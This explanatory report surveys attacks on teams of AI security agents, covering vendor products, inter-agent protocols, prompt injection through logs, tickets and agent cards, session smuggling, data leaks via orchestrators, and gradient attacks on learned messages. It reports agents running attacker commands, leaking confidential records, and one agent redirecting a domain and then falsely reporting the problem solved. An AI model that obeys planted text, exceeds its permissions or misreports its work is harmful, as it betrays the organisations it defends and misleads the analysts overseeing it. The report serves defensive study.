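The agents take their names from security exercises, in which a red team plays the attacker and a blue team defends. According to Microsoft (2026), red agents look for ways into the customer's systems and test whether they work. Blue agents sort alerts, investigate attacks and write detection rules. Green agents decide which weaknesses matter most and coordinate the repairs. A customer can choose a playbook or describe a goal in a chat window, and an orchestration layer assigns the work to suitable agents. These playbooks leave part of the work to the agents' reasoning, unlike the fixed playbooks of older software.

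Besides exchanging messages, the agents all draw on a "security context", which Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* describes as a continuously updated record of the customer's machines, accounts, risks and activity. Hayete Gallot, an executive vice president at Microsoft Security, justified this at the launch by saying that an agent working directly on the raw data would be very slow and produce "terrible results", as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* reports.

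A shared record saves each agent from repeating the same research, but a false entry could mislead every agent that looks it up. In a chain of agents, a false message initially misleads only the agent that receives it. If two agents agree because they read the same entry, their agreement does not independently confirm it. Microsoft advertises that a finding "moves straight to a fix, with fewer handoffs", which leaves fewer points at which someone might notice a mistake.

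A typical investigation begins with the Triage Agent, which gives a verdict on each alert and explains its reasons. Microsoft says the agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in an ordinary queue from Defender, the company's threat-detection product. The Attack Investigation Agent then investigates the much smaller set of confirmed threats, following the evidence across machines, accounts, email and cloud services. It builds a timeline and recommends a response, such as isolating a device. Customers can have both agents start automatically, before an analyst opens the alert.

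The 80% figure measures coverage, not how often the verdicts are right. If the Triage Agent mistakes a harmless event for an attack, the investigation agent or an analyst may notice the error, but if it dismisses a real attack, the case may never reach the deeper investigation.

Microsoft says that Perception asks for human approval before critical actions, gives each agent only the access it needs and logs everything the agents do. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* points out that customers must still decide which actions need approval and how narrowly to limit each agent's permissions.

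Requiring an analyst's approval protects mainly against unnecessary actions. The analyst can refuse to isolate a healthy server, but receives no request when the agents wrongly leave an infected one alone. An intruder who wants to stay hidden would therefore gain more from a false all-clear than from a false alarm. Approval also slows the response to a real attack, and the more actions a customer requires it for, the less the team benefits from the speed of its agents.

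### Google and Wiz

Google has a similar set of agents, spread over several products. Infosecurity Magazine compares Perception to Google's AI Threat Defense, released in May 2026, which uses red, blue and green agents from the cloud security company Wiz. Google Cloud's *Outpace adversaries in the AI era* describes how the Wiz Red Agent simulates an attacker to find exploitable weaknesses.

Microsoft and Wiz use the colours slightly differently. Microsoft's blue agents sort alerts. At Wiz, the red agent runs penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and the green agent automates the triage that follows, according to Computer Weekly.

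Google's SOC product, Google Security Operations, has agents for triage, detection engineering and threat hunting (searching old records for intrusions that raised no alert). Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026), in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, report that the triage agent has investigated more than five million alerts and does in 60 seconds what typically takes an analyst 30 minutes. Both work for Google, and they give no error rate.

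At 30 minutes each, five million alerts would have taken people 2.5 million hours. Analysts would presumably have skipped or skimmed many of them, so even an imperfect agent may be an improvement. With so many alerts, customers can check only a small share of the agent's verdicts. Ramsey and Chakravarty say the agent can help automate closing alerts and responding to them. Analysts have little reason to look again at an alert that was wrongly closed.

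They also describe a test of the detection-engineering agent. Attackers had compromised Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, to reach the organisations that install it. Google had the agent turn intelligence about the attack into a list of behaviours to look for, generate artificial logs of the attack and run them against Google's existing rules. The rules detected the middle of the attack, when the malware ran disguised commands, but missed the initial installation and the final connection to the attackers' server. Google wrote new rules for both. The demonstration is useful, although a test on artificial logs can only cover behaviour that the agent included in them.

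Google Cloud publishes a reference design for organisations building their own team of agents. An analyst asks a coordinating agent, the "SOC manager", to investigate a case. The manager fetches the relevant procedure and any memories of similar incidents, then divides the work. One agent acts as a first-line analyst and collects details of the alert and the affected machines. Another researches which known attackers use similar methods. Both return structured summaries, and the manager sends the agents back for more evidence until the findings satisfy the procedure or it reaches the maximum number of rounds. The manager then writes a report, posts the results to the case and saves new memories for later investigations.

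This is a star graph, with edges only between the manager and each specialist. The specialists cannot communicate directly, so the manager depends on summaries and may never see the log entry behind a claim. An error saved to memory can also influence a later case, after the original message has been forgotten. Under the design, supervisors should be able to approve, override or pause the agents' actions in critical systems. The design is a blueprint, and Google reports no results from an organisation that uses it.

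The table shows which parts of the commercial products are already available to customers. A preview is a version that customers can try before the company considers the product finished.

| Product | Generally available | In preview | Status as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Perception | Four blue agents and the Recon Agent | Integrations and vulnerability shielding | November 2026 |
| Google Security Operations | Triage and investigation agent | Detection engineering, threat hunting, automated containment | June 2026 |
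| Wiz | Blue Agent | Green and Red Agents | April 2026 |

The Microsoft row is based on *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026), and the other rows are based on Ramsey and Chakravarty and on Wiz. Google and Wiz each finished an agent that investigates before finishing the ones that contain attacks or fix weaknesses. This order makes sense, since an analyst can still correct a bad investigation. Google has continued to add restrictions as its agents do more. *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company introduced further controls on AI agents and automated threat responses in November 2026.

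### How far agents already hand work to each other

In an August 2026 post, Cisco wrote that A2A handovers between production security agents "are not shipping anywhere yet". Cisco sells agents for triage, guided response and other SOC tasks, and it owns Splunk, whose software many SOCs use to collect and search their logs. In the post's example, a triage agent adds background information to a 2 a.m. alert within seconds, but a person then has to open one tool to start the response and another to create a ticket.

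A2A could remove these manual steps. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists what it can do, what input it needs and how others must identify themselves. Another agent can then send it a task and follow its progress through defined stages, such as "working", "input required" and "completed". The receiving agent returns the result as an "artifact", which may contain text, data or files. Older automation software needs a separate connector for each product and follows a central script, whereas an agent that receives a task through A2A decides how to carry it out.

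Cisco's statement is about products from different vendors, and "shipping" suggests something a customer can buy. The telecom operator built its own agents and controls both ends of every message. Its triage agent already sends tasks to other agents over A2A, which contradicts Cisco's statement only if the statement is taken literally. The disagreement is smaller still if the operator's rollout was incomplete in the summer of 2026.

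Some vendors describe handovers between agents within their own platforms. Microsoft says its red, blue and green agents hand off to each other automatically. CrowdStrike offers an interface in which analysts define how data and actions flow from one agent to the next. Neither description mentions A2A or shows an agent from one company giving work to an agent from another. Perception can now use alerts and other data from certain outside vendors, but that does not mean it accepts tasks from their agents.

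A2A works in production outside security. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, from August 2026, describes an assistant at the cloud data company Eon. Engineers there had to move three specialist agents into separate programs, and used A2A for them. They would choose it again, but found that it did not pass on the identity of the person asking, or enough information about sources for a second person to check an answer. Both gaps would matter in a SOC, where an analyst may have only minutes to decide whether an agent's verdict rests on good evidence.

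The industry is preparing for handovers between vendors. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Google's Agent Gateway can enforce rules on connections between agents and recognises both A2A and MCP. In July, the security company ExtraHop and several partners formed an alliance to develop a standard architecture for SOCs that run on agents, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *ExtraHop Launches Agentic SOC Alliance to Advance Autonomous Security Operations* (2026). The need for such an alliance supports Cisco's view that the vendors had not yet settled on a standard architecture.

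For now, most messages between commercial security agents probably stay inside one company's platform. This means fewer outsiders handle them, but independent testing is difficult because only the vendor can see the full exchange. Open handovers would be easier to study, but they would also expose each agent to messages from software its owner did not build.

### Teams against single agents

Vendors usually compare their agents with human analysts or older software. A customer deciding between a team of agents and a single agent needs to see those two compared, and there is very little independent evidence.

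*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) reports the most direct test, 348 trials in which language models advised on incidents in IT operations. Teams of agents gave advice specific enough to act on in every trial, while single agents did so in 1.7%. Both took about 40 seconds. Drammeh also found that the teams' solutions were 140 times as correct by the study's measure, and that their quality did not vary.

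These results are extreme enough to treat with caution. Language models' output usually varies from run to run, so a variance of zero may mean that the scoring rewards a format that the team's instructions always produce. A lone agent might do much better if asked for the same specific commands and checks. The study, by a single author, scored written advice, so it cannot show whether a team would contain a real intruder sooner. It is evidence that dividing up a task can improve the answer, but the size of the benefit in a SOC is unknown.

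Other research gives reasons to expect a benefit but does not measure it directly. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, reports that language models struggle with complex incidents when they have no tools and no structured way to reason, and depend on people to get useful results. It presents this as a case for agents that work together. One system it describes, IRCopilot, uses four agents and a tree of subtasks so that the model does not lose track during a long investigation. But a single agent can also have tools, a task tree and a written procedure, so the weakness of a language model without them does not show that several agents are better than one that has them.

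Games offer a safer place to compare designs. *AutoBnB-RAG* (2025) uses *Backdoors & Breaches*, a card game in which incident responders try to uncover the steps of a hidden attack. Language-model agents play in teams with different structures and can look up either technical documents or stories about past incidents. The results can show whether one team structure works better than another, but the game doesn't reproduce the large number of false alerts in real security work or the risk of cutting off customers by mistake.

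*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) finds no comprehensive, standard benchmark for the stages of incident response, which makes it hard to compare systems. The simulated defenders in CAGE 4 have the opposite problem, since they share a benchmark but hardly any of them work in real networks.

Separating permissions is currently a stronger reason to use a team of agents than measured performance. An agent that reads logs containing text from outsiders does not need the power to block traffic, and a team can give that power to another agent. A fair test of performance would give a single agent the same model, tools, procedures and computing budget as the team, then run both on the same incidents. It would measure how many intrusions each missed, how many healthy machines each cut off, and how long each took. Repeating the test with the team's messages delayed or removed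 would show how much its performance depends on them.

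## How an attacker reaches the messages

The ways to reach a team's messages differ mainly in what access an attacker needs first. Some require control of a machine inside the network, while others require only a web request or a support ticket.

| Route | Access needed | Powers gained |
|---|---|---|
| Network link | A position on the path between two agents, or within radio range | Blocking and delaying. Without working encryption and authentication, also reading, altering and injecting |
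| Message queue, shared memory or orchestrator | An account on the system that relays the messages, or a flaw in it | Potentially reading, altering, injecting and blocking. An orchestrator is itself an agent, so taking it over also gives control of an agent |
| Impersonation or false advertising | An identity that other agents accept, or a listing where they look for partners | Injecting, and reading or ignoring whatever other agents send to the impostor |
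| Taking over one agent | Control of its machine, account or software | Control of that agent, and reading of everything it receives |
| Planted text | A way to get text into something an agent reads | None over the channel, but close to control of an agent if its model obeys the text |

Attackers can combine these routes. For example, an attacker who steals a key from one machine could use it to forge messages on a link that had been secure.

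### Why defensive teams are exposed

Unlike most business software, defensive agents can't assume that the network around them is secure, because they do their most important work when it isn't. By the time they start investigating, an intruder may already have an administrator's password or control of a machine that one of the agents runs on.

Security agents also have to read text that attackers write, which includes more than the user names in a login log. A web server records the address each visitor requested and the name of the visitor's browser. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that the visitor chooses this text too, so one request can carry both an attack and instructions to the model that will analyse it. A company can forbid its travel-booking agent to open emails from strangers, but an agent that investigates phishing has to open them.

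An attacker can also influence when the agents communicate. If the attacker deliberately sets off an alarm, one agent will usually send another a report about text that the attacker wrote.

These agents may also be able to disconnect machines. Microsoft has added automatic device isolation to Defender, so a false report that triggered it could take a healthy machine offline.

### The network link

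Many teams of agents have no network link for an attacker to tap. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes local agents from remote ones. Local agents run in the same process as the agent that calls them and exchange messages in its memory. An attacker who can change that memory already controls the whole team, so gains little more by altering its messages.

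Even agents that run locally may send their messages over a network. If another company hosts their language model, the text of each message travels to that company as part of a prompt. Encryption normally protects the connection, but some organisations send these prompts through a gateway that decrypts and forwards them. An attacker who controlled the gateway could read and change the messages.

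Remote agents run as separate services on a network. In A2A they communicate over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that websites use, as Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* explains. An attacker on the network path between them can still see when they communicate and roughly how much they send, and can slow or cut the connection. To read or change a message, the attacker would also have to break into one end of the connection or exploit a mistake in the set-up.

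Interception is a more serious concern for military teams that communicate by radio, since an enemy can jam a radio from a distance, as in NATO's Blue-17 scenario. Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, consider teams of drones and other vehicles that have only intermittent contact and are designed to tolerate missing and inconsistent information. They argue that an adversary could exploit this tolerance by introducing small delays or distortions when agents revise a plan or hand over a task. Each agent's picture of the situation would remain plausible, but the pictures would increasingly differ. The paper contains no experiment.

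Letting the attacker rewrite every message in an experiment is therefore a strong assumption. It is reasonable for a badly secured link, but not for agents that run inside one process or use properly configured HTTPS. It is also reasonable if the attacker controls the system that relays the messages.

### Queues, shared memory and orchestrators

A well-documented case of intercepted defensive commands involved a relay. InfoGuard Labs' *Analyzing and Breaking Defender for Endpoint's Cloud Communication* (2025) examines Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product that runs on a company's computers and receives commands from Microsoft's cloud. These commands resemble those a response agent might send, although Defender is not a team of AI agents.

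Defender regularly checks the cloud service for waiting commands. InfoGuard Labs had to modify the software on its own test machine to see this traffic, because Defender refuses connections with unfamiliar certificates. The weakness was in the cloud service, which ignored the login tokens attached to each request and gave a waiting command to whoever requested it first. An attacker needed only two identifiers, which ordinary users of the target machine could look up.

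An order to isolate a machine could therefore go to the attacker instead of the machine. The attacker could then reply that the machine was already isolated, and analysts would see it listed as isolated while it stayed online. This combines blocking with injection, and also lets the attacker read the order. InfoGuard Labs found that an attacker could return false evidence in the same way, including malicious files for an analyst to open.

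InfoGuard Labs reported the problem in July 2025. Microsoft rated it low severity and had not committed to a fix by October. The attacker must already have a foothold, which may explain the rating, but isolation orders matter mostly after a break-in. Microsoft (2022) had earlier fixed a flaw that let attackers spoof information passing between Defender and its cloud service.

Agents also pass messages through shared memory. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats, including poisoned memory and prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent. A generative AI model proposed the threats and an expert checked them. The list is useful for planning, but it does not measure how likely any of these attacks is to work.

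Companies have already tried to write to the memories of AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) found instructions hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking a button sends the visitor's assistant a prompt to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The aim was advertising. Each click affected one person's assistant at most, whereas a false entry in a shared memory can reach a whole team.

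An orchestrator is the most valuable relay to control. In a star graph with $k$ specialists, all $2k$ directed edges begin or end at the orchestrator, and only two involve any given specialist. With five specialists, an attacker who takes over the orchestrator can therefore interfere with ten channels, while one who takes over a specialist can interfere with only two.

### Impersonation and false advertising

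An attacker may not need access to existing messages if they can impersonate an agent and send new ones. This requires a credential that the other agents accept, or a system that doesn't check credentials. An attacker can also exploit A2A, where agents choose partners by reading Agent Cards written by whoever runs each agent. An agent that falsely lists malware analysis among its skills might receive suspicious files and details of the investigation. It could then return false results or never answer.

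The card can also carry an attack. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) shows that if an agent copies an unknown agent's card into its language model's context, the model may treat text in the card as instructions. Unit 42 warns of cards that imitate the name of a legitimate agent, and of agents that turn malicious after earning trust. These attacks mainly threaten teams of agents that look for new partners while they work. A SOC that lists its five agents in a fixed configuration has no directory for an impostor to join.

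Attackers can also impersonate the people whom agents obey. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* describes a flaw in the AI platform of ServiceNow, which sells software for managing IT requests and incidents. Someone without a login could act as another user and do anything that user was allowed to do. ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and, on 30 October 2025, updated most of the systems it hosts. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, lists the company's AI agents and its virtual agent's programming interface as affected.

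AppOmni, the security company that found the flaw, also points out that ServiceNow's agents normally run with the permissions of the person who starts them. An attacker with a false user identity could therefore have used genuine agents. A US agency's January 2026 assessment, included in GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, recorded no exploitation.

### Taking over one agent

To control an agent directly, an attacker must take over its machine, account or software. Agents that guard individual computers are the easiest to reach, because they run on the machines that intruders are trying to break into. Security software has protections against tampering, but an intruder with administrator rights can try to disable them. An intruder who succeeds can read whatever the agent receives and send whatever it is authorized to send.

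In October 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated "agent session smuggling", an attack in which a hostile agent misleads a partner agent through conversation. The hostile agent can adjust to its partner's replies, whereas text planted in a document usually has only one chance to mislead a model. A2A makes this possible by preserving earlier turns in a session.

In the demonstrations, a financial assistant asked a malicious research assistant for news about the AI market. Before delivering the news, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another test, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news summary.

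A SOC might face the same problem with an outside agent that supplies threat intelligence. The triage agent asks about a suspicious internet address, and before answering, the outside agent asks which machines have contacted that address and what the team plans to do. Some of these questions would be reasonable, which makes the attack hard to spot.

Unit 42 stresses that the technique does not depend on a flaw in A2A, and that the risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents. Its demonstrations begin with the hostile agent already connected, so they show what such an agent can do but not how easily an attacker could get one into a team of security agents.

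### Text planted in material that agents read

Planting text requires the least access of all. Pandey and Bhujang tested it by having GPT-4o-mini, an outdated model, analyse artificial security logs. Each test included 120 malicious entries, to which they added text meant to make the attack look harmless. Blunt orders to disregard earlier instructions never changed how the model classified an entry. Falsely claiming to speak for the security staff worked much better, as did adding text that imitated the end of the log and then an official verdict.

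The table shows how often these two methods succeeded, first without defences and then with the model's output restricted to fixed forms.

| Task | False authority | Imitated verdict | False authority, restricted output | Imitated verdict, restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying an event | 68% | 17% | 33% | 16% |
| Summarising an incident | 49% | 96% | 24% | 38% |
| Recommending a response | 34% | 39% | 20% | 10% |

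The result for summaries matters most to a team of agents, because they often pass each other summaries instead of raw logs. In the 96% case, the model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary. It hardly ever labelled the event "benign". The next agent would receive a message that was authentic and unaltered but misleading. Pandey and Bhujang tested only one model without tools, so they did not measure what the next agent would do.

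In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima (2026) gave an agent Velociraptor, a program that collects evidence from computers and can run commands on them, to investigate a Windows machine that an attacker had breached. Nakajima planted text in the machine's list of scheduled tasks. The text imitated the structure of Velociraptor's output so that the model would mistake part of the evidence for an instruction.

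An attacker could make the agent report that it had found no threat, or make it blame a legitimate Windows task. In other demonstrations, the agent misused Velociraptor's privileges to run the attacker's program and reach a second machine. Limiting the agent's permissions would prevent this misuse but not stop it from hiding evidence or blaming the wrong task.

How often the attack hid evidence depended heavily on how the analyst phrased the request. Nakajima ran 50 trials for each combination of four models and four requests. When the request demanded a strict output format, the attack never worked on three of the models and worked in 12% of trials on the fourth. With looser requests, it worked in up to 100% of trials on Qwen3-235B, but in no more than 34% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent that seems safe in a formal test could therefore still fail when an analyst asks it to take a quick look.

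An attack's success also depends on the model. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as debugging agents that read cloud logs and run commands to fix problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never executed a command planted in the logs exactly as written, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials. When the agents were told not to carry out fixes, most models stopped running planted commands completely, but Llama still ran them in 30% of trials.

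A model that resists one set of attacks may not resist others. In August 2026, the security startup Tenet demonstrated "Ghostjacking" at the DEF CON hacker conference (Infosecurity Magazine, *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, 2026). An attacker sends a web request that a Cloudflare firewall blocks and records word for word. When an analyst asks an AI agent to review the blocked request, the agent follows the instructions inside it. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Claude Code redirected the organisation's web domain to the attacker in nine out of ten attempts and then reported the problem as solved.

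Claude Code and Shah's test agent had different tools and instructions, which may explain much of the difference. Tenet's planted text may also have been better, because Shah used a fixed set, while Tenet also had one AI agent revise an attack after each refusal until another agent accepted it. Tenet sells protection against such attacks and benefits from dramatic results, but fixed tests probably understate what a patient attacker can achieve.

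Researchers have found the same weakness in commercial assistants. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes how text in a log could influence Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, a flaw Google has since fixed. LevelBlue, a security company, demonstrated three similar attacks on AI systems that summarise logs. In January 2026, LevelBlue named Microsoft as the vendor in one case and said Microsoft did not consider it urgent enough to fix immediately.

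### How planted text travels through a team

An agent misled by an attacker's text can pass its content on to other agents that never saw the original. In one of Tenet's demonstrations, an attacker submitted a false error report to Sentry, a service that tracks software faults. Sentry's AI agent presented the report's suggested fix as its own advice. A coding agent trusted that advice and ran the attacker's code, SecurityWeek reports.

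Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, found a similar path through ServiceNow. He created an account that could submit tickets but not read other people's, and put instructions in a ticket's description. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, that agent recruited a more powerful one. Together they copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's own, which the restricted account could read. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, the agents gave a user administrator rights or sent information out by email.

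The attack depended on default settings that let agents find and call each other, and on tools that ran without a person's approval. Because the administrator had started the task, the agents acted with the administrator's permissions, even though the instructions came from someone with far fewer permissions. Costello called the finding "alarming because it isn't a bug in the AI" (The Hacker News, 2025). ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation.

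*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea more systematically, using a team in which an orchestrator could call a database agent and a notification agent that sends emails. The database agent could read confidential records only when a user with the right permissions was asking.

1. The attacker plants text in a public part of the database.
2. An authorised user asks an ordinary question, and the database agent reads the planted text while looking up the answer.
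3. The database agent retrieves confidential records and tells the orchestrator to have them sent to an outside address.
4. The orchestrator passes the order to the notification agent, which sends the email.

The attacker never touches a channel or communicates directly with the orchestrator. Access control also works as designed, because the user is entitled to see the records.

Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the attack succeeded once in every four to nine questions, depending on the size of the database and how much the attacker knew about it. It succeeded once in every 17 to 56 questions with GPT-4.1 and once in every 9 to 20 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It worked only once on o4-mini and never on Claude Sonnet 4.

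Claude Sonnet 4 did fail in a variant without the notification agent, where the attacker tried to have the confidential records copied into the public part of the database. With an orchestrator and a database agent, the attack worked about once in 78 questions on the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 on the larger ones. It never worked when Claude Sonnet 4 ran the database agent alone. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack was slightly less successful with an orchestrator than without one, so tests of a single agent are a poor guide to how a team will behave.

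Naik and colleagues also combined different models in one system. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents, the attack needed 6 to 16 questions. With the roles reversed, it needed at least 84 and often failed altogether. In the first setup, the weaker database agent reworded the planted instruction, which removed the signs that might have made the orchestrator suspicious. A strong model at the centre of a security team may also miss an attack that a weaker log-reading agent has summarised.

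Even a low success rate can be dangerous if people use the system often. If each question leaks data with probability $p$, the chance of at least one leak in $n$ questions is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 1/500$ and 500 questions, this is about 63%. Naik and colleagues note that a company of 100 people could ask 500 questions in five days. This assumes that everyone asks one question a day, has access to the confidential records and retrieves the planted text, so most companies would take longer.

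### Demonstrations and real attacks

There seem to be no publicly known attacks on the messages between agents in a deployed defensive team. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who attacked their own test systems or reported a flaw to the vendor. Unit 42 had not seen session smuggling in real use when it published its work, and the AI Agent Index lists AppOmni's ServiceNow finding as risk research rather than as an incident.

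Attackers already write text for AI systems to read. Besides the cases at more than 90 organisations that CrowdStrike reports, Nakajima cites a malware sample that the security company Check Point described in 2025. The sample contained instructions for an AI system to report no malware. This shows what its creator intended, but not that the instructions worked.

Academic research is of little help in judging how common such attacks could become. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers on the security of language-model agents and scored each on four measures of quality. Real-world applicability had the lowest average score, 2.9 out of 5.

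The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that the channels are safe. Few companies have used teams of agents for long, and the vendors hold most of the records of their agents' messages. A successful attack might also look like an ordinary mistake. If a triage agent dismisses a real intrusion, investigators would have to find the original log entry and trace it through each summary to learn whether the agent misjudged the evidence or obeyed the intruder.

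## Altering the numerical messages of trained agents

Trained agents exchange numbers instead of text, so planted instructions have no effect on them. To mislead one by altering its messages, an attacker has to work out which numbers to change and by how much. In some published experiments, small changes made a well-trained team fail. In others, a similar attack had no effect or even helped the team. None of these experiments took place on a computer network.

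### Why a small change can be enough

Like the DIAL defenders, the agents in most of these experiments score every available action, using their teammates' messages as part of the input. The score $Q(a)$ estimates the total reward that will follow from action $a$, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Changing a message shifts the scores, but the agent's behaviour changes only if a different action then scores highest.

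Let $g(m)$ be the gap between the scores of the best action and another action when the agent receives message $m$. If an attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to the message, the new gap is roughly

$$g(m + \delta) \approx g(m) + \nabla g(m) \cdot \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla g(m)$ measures how strongly the gap responds to each number in the message. If the change to the message can have length at most $\varepsilon$, the most effective change points directly against the gradient and shrinks the gap by $\varepsilon \lVert \nabla g(m) \rVert$. The agent chooses the other action if this reduction is larger than the gap.

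For example, suppose the gap is 0.4, the message consists of two numbers and the gradient is $(0.3, -0.4)$, which has length 0.5. A change of length 1 in the right direction, $(-0.6, 0.8)$, reduces the gap by 0.5 and changes the action. The opposite change would make the agent more certain of its original choice.

In a message of $d$ numbers, random noise typically shifts the gap by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ as much as a calculated change of the same length, and half the time in the wrong direction for the attacker. With 100 numbers, a calculated change is about ten times as strong as a random one. A team can therefore cope well with a noisy channel and still be vulnerable to an attacker.

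During training, DIAL uses the same kind of gradient to work out how agent A's message could help agent B. An attacker with a copy of B's network can calculate this gradient and use it to change the message in a way that harms B instead. Because real networks are not linear, attackers usually take many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and scaling the total change back whenever it exceeds the limit. This method is called projected gradient descent.

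### Earlier attacks on learned messages

Early work on these attacks concerned what agents perceive. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied simulated drones and self-driving cars that help each other detect objects. Each vehicle runs its sensor data through part of a neural network and sends the others the intermediate result, a large grid of numbers. The attacker controlled one vehicle and could change each number it sent by at most 0.1.

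The table shows how well a car detected objects, on a scale from 0 to 100 that counts both missed objects and false detections.

| Cars sharing data | No attack | One car sends altered messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 |

Random noise within the same limit had no effect. The attack weakened as more honest cars took part, because each car combines all the messages and a single false one counts for less. More attackers strengthened it, and when three of six cars coordinated their altered messages, the score fell to 35.1.

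These results assume that the attacker has the victim's network. Tu and colleagues also tested an attacker who trained a substitute network for the same task and used it to calculate the changes. With two cars, the score fell only from 82.2 to 81.3. Two networks can do the same task with completely different intermediate numbers, so a change that disrupts one may have little effect on the other. The score fell to 72.5 when the attacker first intercepted genuine messages and trained the substitute to produce similar ones, so reading the channel can help an attacker alter it.

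Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, attacked decisions instead of perception, without access to the other agents' networks. They took over one member of a team and trained a separate network to write its messages. They rewarded this network when the team did badly and penalized it for straying far from the message the agent would have sent. Apart from its messages, the compromised agent behaved normally.

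In a game where three predators hunt six prey, the attacker's first messages were close to random and did no visible harm. After training, the attack cut the team's reward by 40% in one version of the game and 33% in another. In an easy traffic game, the share of successful runs fell from 99.9% to 87.2%. In a harder version, the drop from 94.9% to 88.8% was smaller than the uncertainty in the result. The attacker doesn't need gradients from the victims, but it needs a lot of practice against the team, which would be hard to get unnoticed on a live network.

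### One victim and a limited change

Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, developed an attack that needs no such practice. Standen and Kim work for DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation. Their attacker has complete knowledge of the agents' networks and can intercept and alter messages, but not inject new ones. At each step, the attacker can mislead only one agent, the victim, by changing some of the messages it receives. The total change to a message has a maximum length of 1:

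$$\lVert \hat m_{ij}^t - m_{ij}^t \rVert_2 \leq 1$$

The limits on the number of victims, the number of messages and the size of each change are meant to make the attack harder to detect. The size limit may be unnecessary, because learned messages are opaque and a receiver has little basis for telling an altered one from a genuine one, as Hu, Yao and colleagues point out in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026). *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022), which introduced the single-victim setting, lets the attacker change a subset of the messages arbitrarily. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) also sets no limit on size, but gives the attacker only a certain probability of altering each message. Standen and colleagues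 therefore assume an attacker with worst-case knowledge but less than worst-case power to alter a message.

In previous studies, researchers arbitrarily chose which messages to alter, or used teams so small that there was only one message to choose. An arbitrary choice can waste much of an attack. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, found that in one learned communication method, 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication, so an attacker who picked a channel at random would usually pick one that carried little of it.

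Standen and colleagues use the gradient to choose. Let $L_j$ be the attacker's loss function, a formula that measures progress towards the attacker's goal for victim $j$. The influence of the message from agent $i$ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all the numbers $k$ in that message:

$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial L_j}{\partial m_{ij,k}} \right|$$

The attacker alters the messages with the highest values of $P_{ij}$. The victim is the agent for which these values have the largest total, and the attacker acts only when that total exceeds a threshold. To calculate the values, the attacker needs every agent's network and current observation, which is a lot to know.

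### Changing an action and doing harm

Standen and colleagues define a successful attack as one that changes the victim's action, so a successful attack may do no harm. For example, making a vehicle turn right instead of left does not delay it if both routes to its destination are equally fast.

The standard "untargeted" loss function ignores this difference. It makes the original action less likely and treats every alternative as equally good. Standen and colleagues propose two others, both based on the value the team loses if the victim takes action $a$ instead of the best one:

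$$Q_{\text{diff}}(a) = \max_b Q(b) - Q(a)$$

The "maximum" loss function pushes the victim towards the action with the lowest score. This does the most damage if it works, but the worst action usually has the most ground to make up and is therefore the hardest to bring about. The "weighted" loss function is a compromise that pushes towards every inferior action in proportion to its lost value. If $p(a)$ is the probability that corresponds to an action's score, the attacker tries to increase

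$$\sum_a w(a) \log p(a), \qquad w(a) = \frac{Q_{\text{diff}}(a)}{\sum_b Q_{\text{diff}}(b)}$$

The following table applies this to a network defender with made-up scores.

| Action | Score | Lost value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep monitoring | −2 | 0 | 0% |
| Analyse a machine | −2.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Restore a machine | −4 | 2 | 19% |
| Block a subnet | −10 | 8 | 76% |

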